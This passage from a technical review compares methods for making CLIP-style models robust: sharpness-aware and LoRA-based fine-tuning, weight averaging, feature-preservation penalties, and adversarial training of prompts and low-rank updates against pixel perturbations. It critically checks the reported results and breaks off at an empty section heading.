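Here $\varepsilon$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Suppose a sharp minimum has a loss of zero that rises by $50d^2$ at distance $d$, and a flat minimum has a loss of 0.1 that rises by $0.5d^2$. Ordinary training favours the sharp minimum because its loss is lower. With $\rho = 0.1$, the highest losses in the two neighbourhoods are 0.5 and 0.105, so SAM favours the flat minimum.

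Finding the worst $\varepsilon$ exactly would take too long. SAM instead takes a single step uphill,

$$\hat\varepsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert},$$

computes the gradient at $w+\hat\varepsilon$, and uses that gradient to update $w$. Each update therefore needs two gradient computations, which roughly doubles the training time.

The hope that flatness helps with shifted data has some basis in how a layer works. If a linear layer $W$ receives $x+\delta$ instead of $x$, its output is the same as if the input had stayed at $x$ and the weights had changed by

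$$E = \frac{W\delta\, x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

A model that tolerates small changes to its weights should therefore tolerate some small changes to its inputs. This is only an analogy, because each input needs a different $E$ and a new domain may change the inputs a lot.

### SAM on the factors of LoRA

The simplest way to combine SAM with LoRA is to perturb the two trained matrices. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-LoRA*, worked out what this does to the full weight matrix. Changing $B$ by $\varepsilon_B$ and $A$ by $\varepsilon_A$ changes $W$ by

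$$\varepsilon_W = B\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B A + \varepsilon_B\varepsilon_A.$$

In their measurements the last term was more than 10,000 times smaller than the others, so it can be ignored. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$. The gradients for the factors are $GA^\top$ for $B$ and $B^\top G$ for $A$, which gives

$$\varepsilon_W \approx c\,\big(BB^\top G + GA^\top A\big),$$

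where $c$ is a positive number that sets the size. The columns of the first term lie in the column space of $B$, and the rows of the second lie in the row space of $A$.

A 2 by 2 example makes the restriction visible. If $B = (1,0)^\top$ and $A = (1,0)$, the perturbation is proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2g_{11} & g_{12} \\ g_{21} & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The loss may be extremely sensitive to the bottom-right weight, but SAM on the factors barely perturbs it. For a 768 by 768 matrix and rank 2, the perturbation is confined to a subspace with 3,068 of the 589,824 possible dimensions. This subspace could still shift as $A$ and $B$ change, but Liu and colleagues found that both matrices settled early in training.

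Flatness in the factors also depends on how LoRA splits the update between them. If the factors are single numbers, $b=a=1$ and $b=10$, $a=0.1$ both give $ba=1$, and therefore the same model. Adding 0.1 to each factor changes the product to 1.21 in the first case and 2.02 in the second. SAM can therefore lower its objective by rebalancing the factors, without making the model less sensitive to changes in $W$.

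Liu and colleagues trained T5-base, a small language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then compared the loss surfaces that different training methods produced. Applying SAM to the LoRA factors gave the flattest surface when they varied the LoRA parameters. When they varied all the weights, this method still gave a flatter surface than plain LoRA, but the loss rose sharply.

### Widening the search

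Bi-LoRA adds a second low-rank module whose only job is to supply the perturbation:

$$\min_{B_1,A_1}\ \max_{\lVert B_2A_2\rVert_F\le\rho} L(W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)$$

One gradient computation updates both modules, the first to lower the loss and the second to raise it. The method scales the second module back if its total size across all layers exceeds $\rho$, and discards it after training. The perturbation is still low-rank, but it no longer has to share the directions of $B_1$ and $A_1$. Liu and colleagues found that the perturbation kept changing until the last fifth of training.

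This removes most of the training time that SAM adds. On Llama 3.1-8B, a training step took 9 per cent longer than with plain LoRA, compared with 115 per cent longer when SAM was applied to the LoRA factors. However, the second module carries over from one batch to the next, so its perturbation is not the worst one for the current batch.

Llama 3.1-8B averaged 49.8 on four tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and programming after instruction tuning with plain LoRA, 50.6 with SAM on the LoRA factors and 51.2 with Bi-LoRA. Training both Bi-LoRA modules to lower the loss gave 49.9, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. Removing Bi-LoRA's size limit cut the average to 47.7.

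On the larger Qwen 2.5-14B, Bi-LoRA averaged 66.6 and SAM applied to the LoRA factors averaged 65.6. Adding random noise to the full weights also gave 65.6, with half as many gradient computations as SAM. If random noise works as well as SAM's chosen direction, restricting SAM to LoRA's own directions may remove most of its advantage.

Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EFlat-LoRA*, took a different route to the same goal. They estimate the gradient for the full matrix from the gradients of the two factors, work out SAM's perturbation $E^W$ from it, and transfer the whole perturbation to $B$:

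$$E^B = \frac{1}{s}\,E^W A^+$$

Here $s$ is LoRA's scaling factor and $A^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $A$. The efficient version avoids a second gradient computation by reusing a moving average of earlier perturbations.

Deng and colleagues describe this as moving a perturbation of the full weights into the low-rank space without changing the maximum loss. That can't be true in general, because the perturbation applied to $W$ is $sE^BA = E^WA^+A$, and multiplying by $A^+A$ removes everything outside the row space of $A$. The search is therefore narrower than with SAM on both factors, although perturbing only one matrix avoids interference between two perturbations.

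The method still raised accuracy on several standard tests. RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, averaged 82.3 per cent on six tasks with few training examples, compared with 80.0 for LoRA and 81.3 for SAM applied to the factors. The LoRA and SAM figures come from an earlier paper. With CLIP and one image per class, the average over five datasets rose from 79.2 to 80.1. With 16 images per class, it was 89.9, below LoRA's 90.2.

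None of these results establishes that flatness helps LoRA under distribution shift. Deng and colleagues attribute the RoBERTa gain to better generalisation under shift, but they describe no shifted test set. Liu and colleagues' tests differ from the instruction data used for training, but without a matching test on the training distribution, a gain on them may reflect a model that is better overall. The evidence on unseen domains is indirect, and among adapters on PACS, flatness was only loosely related to accuracy.

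### Averaging weights along a training run

SAM searches for a flat region during training, and weight averaging is meant to find a point near the middle of such a region by averaging weights that training has already visited. For example, if a weight moves back and forth between 0.9 and 1.1 around a minimum at 1, its average is close to 1. SWAD (Cha et al., 2021) averages the weights from many steps of one run, using the validation loss to choose which stretch of steps to include. The final model is an ordinary network of the original size.

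With LoRA, averaging the factors isn't the same as averaging their products, as with merging modules from different domains. Suppose two checkpoints, written as pairs of single numbers $(b,a)$, are $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$. Their products are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. The mean factors are 2 and 2, with a product of 4. In general,

$$\frac1k\sum_i B_iA_i - \bar B\bar A = \frac1k\sum_i (B_i-\bar B)(A_i-\bar A),$$

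where $k$ is the number of checkpoints and the bars mark averages. The difference is small when the checkpoints are close together, as they usually are late in a single run. Between separate runs it can be large. The pairs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ give exactly the same update, but averaging their factors gives no update at all.

Averaging the products is safe but takes more storage. The average of $k$ updates of rank $r$ can have rank up to $kr$, so one has to store either every checkpoint's factors or a running average of the full matrix. For a 768 by 768 layer at rank 2, the running average has 589,824 numbers, compared with 3,072 for a single LoRA update.

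### Interpolating with the pretrained model

WiSE-FT, from Wortsman and colleagues, averages two particular points: the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$.

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the pretrained model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. CLIP's text vectors serve as the pretrained classifier, so the classifier can be interpolated along with the encoder.

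*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) lists results for CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and four shifted versions of it: a newly collected test set, renditions, sketches, and photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. Zero-shot CLIP scored 68.3 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 59.5 on the shifted sets. Full fine-tuning raised the ImageNet score to 81.3 but left the shifted average almost unchanged at 59.1. WiSE-FT scored 81.7 and 64.4, so it kept the gain from fine-tuning and improved on both models under shift. The WiSE-FT and fine-tuning figures come from different papers, but that is unlikely to explain the five-point gap between their shifted averages.

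Interpolation helps less when the pretrained model is poor at the task. On iWildCam, a dataset of camera-trap photographs, zero-shot CLIP had a macro-F1 score of 11.0 at unseen cameras. (Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each species and averages over species.) WiSE-FT scored 30.8 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 33.1 with $\alpha = 0.8$, its best setting, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.6.

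With LoRA, the same formula becomes

$$(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha(W_0+BA) = W_0 + \alpha BA.$$

Interpolating between the pretrained and LoRA-tuned weights only rescales the low-rank update by $\alpha$. Anyone with a trained LoRA module can therefore try ten values of $\alpha$ without retraining, by multiplying one of the two factors by $\alpha$. Multiplying both would scale the update by $\alpha^2$. A newly trained classification head needs its own pretrained counterpart to interpolate with, such as CLIP's text vectors. A smaller update isn't guaranteed to be more robust, so choosing $\alpha$ requires testing on a held-out domain.

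A prompt can be interpolated with a pretrained prompt only if one of the same form exists. A prompt of four learned vectors has a natural counterpart in the vectors for the words "a photo of a", but a prompt of 16 randomly initialized vectors has none. One can still average the text vectors that the learned and hand-written prompts produce for each class, since these always have the same dimension, but this interpolates the classifier rather than the prompt.

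### Pulling features towards the pretrained ones

Networks with similar weights can have different features, and vice versa. MIRO, which Cha and colleagues proposed after SWAD, works on the features. It adds a loss term that rewards high mutual information between the features of the model being trained and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. Roughly, the old features should still be predictable from the new ones. The frozen copy doubles the number of parameters in memory during training.

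Lee and colleagues list DomainBed averages that allow comparisons on the same pretrained network, all with full fine-tuning:

| Pretrained network | ERM (%) | SWAD (%) | MIRO (%) | MIRO with SWAD (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RegNetY, Instagram images | 68.0 | 73.2 | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 61.1 | – | 73.7 | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 67.1 | – | 73.9 | – |

On RegNetY, the two methods together gained 9.3 points, less than the sum of their separate gains (5.2 and 6.1) but more than either. Averaging weights and preserving features therefore seem to fix partly different problems. The combination did especially well on TerraIncognita, where it scored 64.3 per cent against 51.4 for ERM.

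The CLIP rows are less convincing. With OpenAI's model, MIRO gained 12.6 points over a weak baseline of 61.1, but Shu and colleagues reached 76.7 by fully fine-tuning the same network without MIRO. With the LAION-2B model, plain ERM with rank-2 LoRA averaged 74.7, slightly more than MIRO's 73.9. On DomainNet, MIRO scored 50.6, fully fine-tuned ERM 52.2 and LoRA 61.5. A low-rank update already limits how far the features can move, so a penalty with the same purpose may add little. These results don't include a comparison of LoRA with and without MIRO's penalty, which would test this. Like CORAL's penalty, a MIRO penalty on the image features would have no effect with a text prompt.

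### Implicit ensembling

An ensemble of several fine-tuned models is usually more robust than one, but training several large models is expensive. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues try to get a similar effect from a single run. They start from Mixout, an older method that resets a random selection of weights to their pretrained values at every training step. Their version, GMixout, works in longer episodes:

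1. Select a random tenth of the weights and freeze the rest.
2. Train the selected weights for $k$ steps, for example 100.
3. Average the result with the weights from before the episode, giving each half the total.
4. Select another random tenth and continue from the average.

The third step amounts to WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 0.5$, applied repeatedly to a small part of the network. But the starting point changes with every episode, so the method doesn't keep pulling the model back to the original CLIP.

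Aminbeidokhti and colleagues justify the longer episodes with a formula for the expected error of $M$ averaged models on shifted data:

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance} + O(\bar\Pi^2)$$

The variance measures how much one model's predictions differ between training runs, and the covariance measures how much different models' predictions vary together. The last term grows as the models' weights move apart. With ten models and a variance of 1, the two middle terms sum to 0.91 if the covariance is 0.9, but only 0.28 if it is 0.2. Mixout changes its selection at every step, so successive versions of the model make nearly identical predictions. Training each selection for longer makes these predictions more varied.

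The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/16 on shifted data. For DomainNet, models were trained on one of four domains and tested on the other three. The iWildCam column gives macro-F1 on images from unseen cameras, and the last column averages the same four shifted ImageNet sets as before.

| Method | DomainNet (%) | iWildCam | ImageNet shifts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 70.1 | 12.7 | 59.1 |
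| Full fine-tuning | 61.5 | 36.4 | 56.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, moving average of weights | 61.6 | 34.2 | 56.5 |
| Average of five fine-tuned models | 65.0 | 37.6 | 60.0 |
| LoRA | 69.0 | 35.9 | 59.9 |
| Fixed random selection of weights | 69.4 | 35.2 | 60.5 |
| Mixout | 67.3 | 32.9 | 54.4 |
| GMixout | 72.6 | 38.4 | 60.7 |

Averaging weights along a single run, which worked well for SWAD, gave almost no improvement here. A likely reason is that the average includes only weights from that run. If fine-tuning has already damaged CLIP's pretrained features at all of those points, averaging can't restore them.

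The fairest control for GMixout is the fixed random selection, because it updates the same number of weights at a time, though the match isn't exact because GMixout can eventually change every weight. GMixout scored 3.2 points higher than this control on both DomainNet and iWildCam, but only 0.2 points higher on the ImageNet shifts. An ablation on DomainNet's sketches supports GMixout's use of random selection, since the same averaging schedule without it scored 68.3 per cent, against 75.3 for GMixout.

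GMixout beat the zero-shot model on DomainNet, which none of the methods in the preliminary test had done. But in the fuller comparison, three existing methods also beat the zero-shot model, and the best of them, PACE, averaged 71.5. Some of the other methods scored suspiciously low. CLIPood scored 61.6, no better than full fine-tuning, and training a linear probe before full fine-tuning scored 60.0, although Kumar and colleagues had found that this two-stage procedure helped.

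The main results leave out WiSE-FT, which would have been a strong baseline. With the same CLIP model, its published average on the four ImageNet shifts is 64.4, well above GMixout's 60.7. The zero-shot scores in the two sets of results differ by only 0.4 points, so differences in the tests probably don't explain the gap. GMixout also scored below zero-shot CLIP on two of the four shifts, the renditions and the difficult photographs.

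For a model of this size, GMixout used modestly less memory than full fine-tuning (2.6 gigabytes instead of 3.2), but each step took 123 milliseconds instead of 70. LoRA used 2.3 gigabytes and took 78 milliseconds per step. The memory reduction matters more for large models. GMixout could train a larger CLIP model on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, which had too little memory for full fine-tuning of that model.

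In a small experiment on demographic groups instead of image domains, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to recognise toxic comments without showing it the demographic labels. Worst-group accuracy was 63.6 per cent with full fine-tuning, 58.5 with LoRA, 67.6 with Mixout and 69.0 with GMixout. Here LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning, and most of GMixout's gain over full fine-tuning came from the original Mixout.

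### Preserving features that have a meaning

A penalty on all changes to the features can also block useful ones. Morelli and colleagues therefore try to control which kinds of change are allowed, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites CLIP's image vector $r$ as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary:

$$s = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e r), \qquad \tilde r = W_d s$$

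TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The columns of $W_d$ are directions in CLIP's feature space, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as ladders or red paint. Morelli and colleagues train the autoencoder on the original CLIP's vectors and then freeze it.

During fine-tuning, let $\Delta r$ be the change in an image's vector and $\Delta s$ the change in its dictionary features. The method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the classification loss:

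$$\lambda_1\lVert\Delta r - W_d\Delta s\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2\,\frac1p\sum_{k:\,s_k^0=0} |s_k^{ft}|$$

The first is large when the dictionary can't account for the change, and the second is large when the fine-tuned model activates features that were inactive for the same image in the original CLIP. Here $p$ is the size of the dictionary, and $s^0$ and $s^{ft}$ are the features before and after fine-tuning. The model can still strengthen or weaken features that were already active. In one example, CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. After fine-tuning, the "schooner" feature was still active, but the "pirate ship" feature was stronger and the model classified the image correctly.

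SAE-FT trains the whole image encoder, so it isn't a parameter-efficient method, though LoRA in the encoder could use the same penalties. Morelli and colleagues compare it with a much simpler penalty, $\lambda\lVert\Delta r\rVert_2^2$, which discourages every change equally:

| Training | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet shifts (%) | iWildCam, unseen cameras | FMoW, worst group (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
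| No penalty | 81.3 | 59.1 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| Penalty on all changes | 82.8 | 64.5 | 34.7 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 38.1 | 42.8 |

On ImageNet and the satellite images of FMoW, staying close to the pretrained features clearly helped, but the dictionary added almost nothing, and Morelli and colleagues call its gain marginal. On iWildCam, by contrast, the simple penalty did slightly worse than no penalty, and SAE-FT scored 3.4 points higher than the simple penalty. SAE-FT's standard deviation there was 1.6 over three runs, so this only suggests that selective preservation helps when CLIP's own features are inadequate.

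### When the pretrained features are the problem

All of these penalties are meant to preserve the pretrained features, which may be undesirable in pathology. Models pretrained on microscope images of tissue also learn features that identify the scanner and the stain, which differ between hospitals. A classifier built on these features can learn to use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

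In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten pathology foundation models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. They measured robustness with an index that is high when images with similar features more often share a tissue type or disease than a hospital. The index rose for every model, from 0.72 to 0.87 on average.

The change was most striking for the model Phikon-v2, which they tested on lymph-node images from five Dutch hospitals that were not in the fine-tuning data. They grouped the images by their features and measured how well the groups matched the hospital and the presence of cancer, using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The index fell from 0.46 to 0.01 for hospital and rose from 0.00 to 0.67 for cancer. A strong pull towards the original features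 would have worked against both changes.

The models also remained generally useful. The average over 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, rose for all ten models, from 54.9 to 56.6. For one model, Filiot and colleagues also tested whether features from each layer could match the same piece of tissue across scanners. After fine-tuning, the model reached a given level of performance about eight layers earlier. This suggests that the correction reached deep into the network, and that an adapter placed after the encoder might not achieve as much.

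The training used no labels and aimed directly at invariance to scanners and stains, so the study doesn't test ordinary fine-tuning. Filiot and colleagues don't disclose the loss or which parameters they trained, so the recipe may itself include some pull towards the pretrained model. The robustness index describes the features, and they acknowledge that it doesn't directly measure accuracy on a specific task under shift.

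Their clustering test is still easy to run before choosing any of these penalties, since it needs only stored features, class labels and a record of where each image came from. Pretrained features that group by class give good reason to preserve them. If the features group by hospital or camera, a strong penalty would preserve that shortcut too, so its weight should be chosen on data from a hospital or camera not used in training.

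## Adversarial training of prompts and low-rank updates

Sharpness-aware minimisation prepares a model for the worst small change to its weights. Adversarial training does the same for the worst small change to its input. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, it looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the trained parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed image:

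$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much an attacker can change each colour value of each pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows a change of at most 4.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the solution by shifting the pixels in several small steps to raise the loss while keeping the image within the budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one step. AutoAttack, a common test, combines four attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

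Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed, so weaker attacks give higher scores.

### What each module can change

The objective is the same for every module, but the minimisation runs over different parameters:

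| Trained part | Minimised over | Attacked image's vector | Text vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text prompt | Context vectors $V$ | Fixed | Can change |
| Visual prompt | Prompt vectors or pixels | Can change, through frozen weights | Fixed |
| LoRA in the image encoder | $A$ and $B$ | Can change | Fixed |
| Whole image encoder | All its weights | Can change | Fixed |

The limits of a text prompt follow from the first row. Let $Z(x)$ be the set of image vectors that an attacker can reach from $x$:

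$$Z(x) = \{\, f(x+\delta) : \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The model withstands every attack on $x$ if

$$(w_y - w_k)^\top z > 0 \quad\text{for every } z \in Z(x) \text{ and every wrong class } k,$$

where the text vectors $w$ have length 1. The prompt affects $w$ but not $Z(x)$. It can turn the boundary between two classes away from directions in which the image encoder is easily disturbed, but it can't make the encoder less sensitive.

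In this invented example, a picture of a dog has the image vector $z = (1, 0.4)$. The model outputs "dog" if $az_1 + bz_2$ is positive, where $(a,b)$ is the text vector for "dog" minus the text vector for "cat". An attacker can lower the first coordinate of $z$ by 1.5 or the second by 0.7, but not both.

| Prompt | $(a,b)$ | Clean score | First coordinate attacked | Second coordinate attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
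| Hand-written | (1, 0.5) | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.85 |
| Learned, version 1 | (0.2, 1) | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Learned, version 2 | (0.5, 1) | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

The first learned prompt only moves the weakness, though it would appear robust if tested with the attack that broke the hand-written prompt. The second removes the weakness completely. If the attacker could lower the second coordinate by 1.2 or more, no values of $a$ and $b$ would work.

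Similarly, if an attacker can alter a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat so that both produce the same vector, no text prompt can protect both pictures.

### Training the whole image encoder

CLIP's image encoder is very vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) lists results for CLIP ViT-B/32 on nine datasets under a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. The original CLIP averages 59.6 per cent clean accuracy and 2.4 per cent robust accuracy.

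The first widely used remedy was TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022. It fine-tunes the image encoder on adversarially perturbed ImageNet images, using the frozen text vectors of ImageNet's class names as the classifier. The original version used two PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 1/255. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) criticised it as effective only against extremely small perturbations.

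TeCoA also greatly reduces clean accuracy on other datasets. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. Training uses only the text vectors for ImageNet's thousand classes, so it can distort features needed for other class names. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the image vector, so the length can drift. This harms systems such as LLaVA, which feed CLIP's unnormalised vectors to a language model.

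Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. With $\phi_0$ as the original image encoder and $\phi$ as the one in training, it solves

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \lVert \phi(x_i+\delta) - \phi_0(x_i) \rVert_2^2.$$

The loss trains the encoder to keep the vector of an attacked image close to the original vector of the clean one. Since $\delta = 0$ is within the budget, the loss also limits how far the clean vectors move. Schlarmann and colleagues show that if the largest distance for an image is $r$, its cosine with any text vector changes by at most $2r/\lVert\phi_0(x)\rVert$. CLIP's predicted class can't change if its cosine exceeds that of every other class by more than twice this amount, whatever the class names are. This isn't a guarantee in practice, because PGD may underestimate $r$.

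On Fu and Zhang's nine datasets, FARE averages much higher clean accuracy than TeCoA (46.6 against 33.9 per cent) but somewhat lower robust accuracy (17.8 against 21.1 per cent). Inside LLaVA, FARE did better on both. Schlarmann and colleagues trained both encoders at 2/255 and averaged LLaVA's scores on four captioning and question-answering tests. With FARE, LLaVA scored 71.1 on clean images and 33.2 under a strong PGD-type attack at 2/255, compared with 61.6 and 28.3 with TeCoA and 76.2 and 2.3 with the original CLIP.

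Researchers also continue to work on the whole encoder. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets a limit for each image on how far its features can drift from the original ones. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a CLIP model adversarially from scratch. They report better robustness and clean recognition than earlier fine-tuned models.

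### Prompts trained on attacked images

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, trained only a text prompt, which takes much less computation. Their method, AdvPT, attacks each training image once, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, to push its vector away from the original position. It stores the resulting vectors and trains a prompt of 32 learned vectors to match them with the right class names. The image encoder is frozen, so it doesn't need to run again during training.

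This saves time, but it isn't quite the min-max objective, because the attacked images stay the same while the prompt changes. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows both encoders but not the learned prompt, so their tests could miss a weakness like the one in the example's first learned prompt.

APT, which Li, Guan and colleagues published in 2024, generates new attacks against the current prompt at every training step. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*, compare it with AdvPT and with a method of their own. The mixture learns several prompts, usually eight, and a small router sets their weights for each image. All the prompts use the same TeCoA-trained ViT-B/32, and the attacker has access to the learned prompts. The budget is 4/255, and the scores are averages over 11 datasets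 with all the training data:

| Prompt | Clean (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) | AutoAttack score as share of clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written | 33.1 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 29% |
| AdvPT | 58.8 | 15.3 | 13.6 | 23% |
| APT | 54.9 | 23.7 | 19.6 | 36% |
| Mixture | 56.6 | 25.9 | 21.2 | 37% |
| APT, separate context for each class | 59.4 | 27.1 | 22.5 | 38% |
| Mixture, separate contexts for each class | 58.4 | 27.3 | 22.7 | 39% |

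AdvPT added almost 26 points of clean accuracy but only about 4 points under AutoAttack, and a smaller share of its correct answers stayed correct under attack. It seems to have made the model better at the task without making it harder to attack. Compared with AdvPT, APT scored 6.0 points higher under AutoAttack and 3.9 points lower in clean accuracy. This comparison is probably the best available estimate of what attacking the current prompt adds, although Zhao and colleagues changed AdvPT's settings to match APT's.

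The case for mixtures is weaker. Zhao and colleagues controlled for the total number of vectors by comparing four prompts of 16 vectors with one prompt of 64. Across five datasets, the four short prompts averaged 4.3 points higher in robust accuracy and 6.4 points higher in clean accuracy. But a single APT prompt with a separate context for each class did better than the mixture with shared contexts, and when both used separate contexts, the mixture's advantage was only 0.2 points. More freedom to move the text vectors clearly helps, but it may not matter much whether that freedom comes from multiple prompts or from separate contexts for each class.

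An ablation on Caltech101 with 16 images per class probably overstates the mixture's benefit. The mixture raises PGD accuracy from 56.8 to 60.1 per cent and clean accuracy from 86.3 to 87.0. Zhao and colleagues describe this test as using separate contexts, but the baseline's scores exactly match those of APT with a shared context. When both methods use shared contexts, the mixture's PGD gain on the same dataset is only 0.9 points.

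### Classes outside the training data

A prompt that resists attacks on its training classes can make other classes more vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues trained prompts on Caltech101 and tested them on nine other datasets, again at 4/255. APT averaged 14.8 per cent accuracy on clean images and 3.4 per cent under PGD, while the mixture averaged 18.4 and 4.9. They present the mixture's gain as better generalisation, but in their own results both learned prompts did worse on average than hand-written prompts, which averaged 27.4 per cent on clean images and 6.7 per cent under PGD on the same nine datasets.

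Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, observed this during training. On Caltech101, the loss under attack stayed stable for the training classes but kept rising for the others. They suspect the prompt learns shortcuts, patterns that defeat the attacks on the training classes but have little to do with what the pictures show.

Their method, ADAPT, trains decoy prompts to pick up these shortcuts and steers the real prompt away from them:

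1. Attack the images using the current target prompt.
2. Train a decoy prompt to classify the attacked images, with a penalty for resembling the hand-written prompt.
3. Train the target prompt on the same images with two additional terms. One keeps its text vectors close to the hand-written ones, and the other pushes it away from the decoy.
4. Discard the decoys after training.

The term that separates the prompts is

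$$\mathcal{L}_{orth} = \cos^2(\bar t_{target},\, \bar t_{decoy}),$$

where each $\bar t$ is a text vector averaged over all classes. This is an odd quantity to control. CLIP chooses between two classes by the difference between their text vectors, and anything the two vectors have in common cancels out. Two prompts can have orthogonal averages and still separate dogs from cats along the same shortcut. Chen and colleagues prove that the target prompt is robust on new classes if every class vector contains little of the shortcut, but this loss doesn't ensure that.

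The term still helped in practice. Without it, the decoys can't influence the target prompt, and accuracy on unseen classes fell from 39.0 to 37.5 per cent on clean inputs and from 15.7 to 13.2 per cent under PGD. Removing the term that keeps the prompt close to the hand-written one lowered these scores more, to 34.1 and 12.5 per cent.

The next table shows averages over ten datasets at 4/255. The prompts were trained on half the classes, with 16 images per class. FAP and the second version of ADAPT learn prompts for both encoders. The published averages are too low because Chen and colleagues divided the totals for ten datasets by eleven. The figures below correct this, on the assumption that the AutoAttack column has the same error.

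| Method | Seen, clean (%) | Seen, PGD (%) | Unseen, clean (%) | Unseen, PGD (%) | Unseen, AutoAttack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA, hand-written prompt | 44.6 | 14.9 | 41.9 | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| APT | 60.0 | 28.8 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| ADAPT, text only | 61.3 | 28.9 | 38.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| FAP | 59.5 | 29.4 | 40.0 | 16.5 | 13.4 |
| ADAPT, both encoders | 58.3 | 30.0 | 41.6 | 18.1 | 15.2 |

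ADAPT recovers most of what APT loses on unseen classes and keeps APT's gains on seen ones. The text-only version never beats the hand-written prompt on unseen classes, but the version with prompts in both encoders beats it by 0.7 points under AutoAttack, with about the same clean accuracy. This fits the earlier derivation, since visual prompts can change which image vectors an attacker can reach.

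The ranking also depends on the attack. FAP is slightly ahead of the hand-written prompt under 100-step PGD but 1.1 points behind it under AutoAttack.

### Low-rank updates

LoRA in the image encoder can reduce the encoder's sensitivity directly, so it doesn't depend on an earlier round of adversarial training. Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, put rank-2 LoRA in both of CLIP's encoders and solve

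$$\min_{A,B}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L(W_0+BA,\ \delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. At each iteration, they update $\delta$ between one and ten times and then update $A$ and $B$.

The whole batch shares one perturbation, which also carries over to the next batch. A shared perturbation can't raise the average loss more than separate ones can:

$$\max_\delta \frac1M\sum_i L(x_i+\delta) \;\le\; \frac1M\sum_i \max_{\delta_i} L(x_i+\delta_i)$$

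Training therefore minimises an easier objective than usual, which makes the results surprising. With 16 images per class and six updates of $\delta$, CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy over eight datasets under 20-step PGD with a budget of 2, presumably 2/255. Its clean accuracy was 83.8 per cent. Ordinary LoRA scored 10.0 per cent under the same attack and 85.0 per cent on clean images. A gain of 57 points in robust accuracy for a loss of about one point in clean accuracy would be remarkable.

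Ghiasvand and colleagues used a budget of 10 for FGSM and 2 for PGD. Any perturbation allowed by a budget of 2 is also allowed by a budget of 10, so true robust accuracy can't be higher at 10. But on DTD, a texture dataset, one of their models trained with one image per class scored 33.4 per cent under FGSM and 6.1 under PGD, with 42.1 on clean images. The FGSM score is therefore at least 27 points too high. The PGD scores may be sound, but it's hard to tell without AutoAttack results.

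These scores can't be compared directly with those for APT or ADAPT, because the budget, attack and pretrained encoder all differ. The experiments suggest that adversarial training through a rank-2 update has an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

### Checking a claim of robustness

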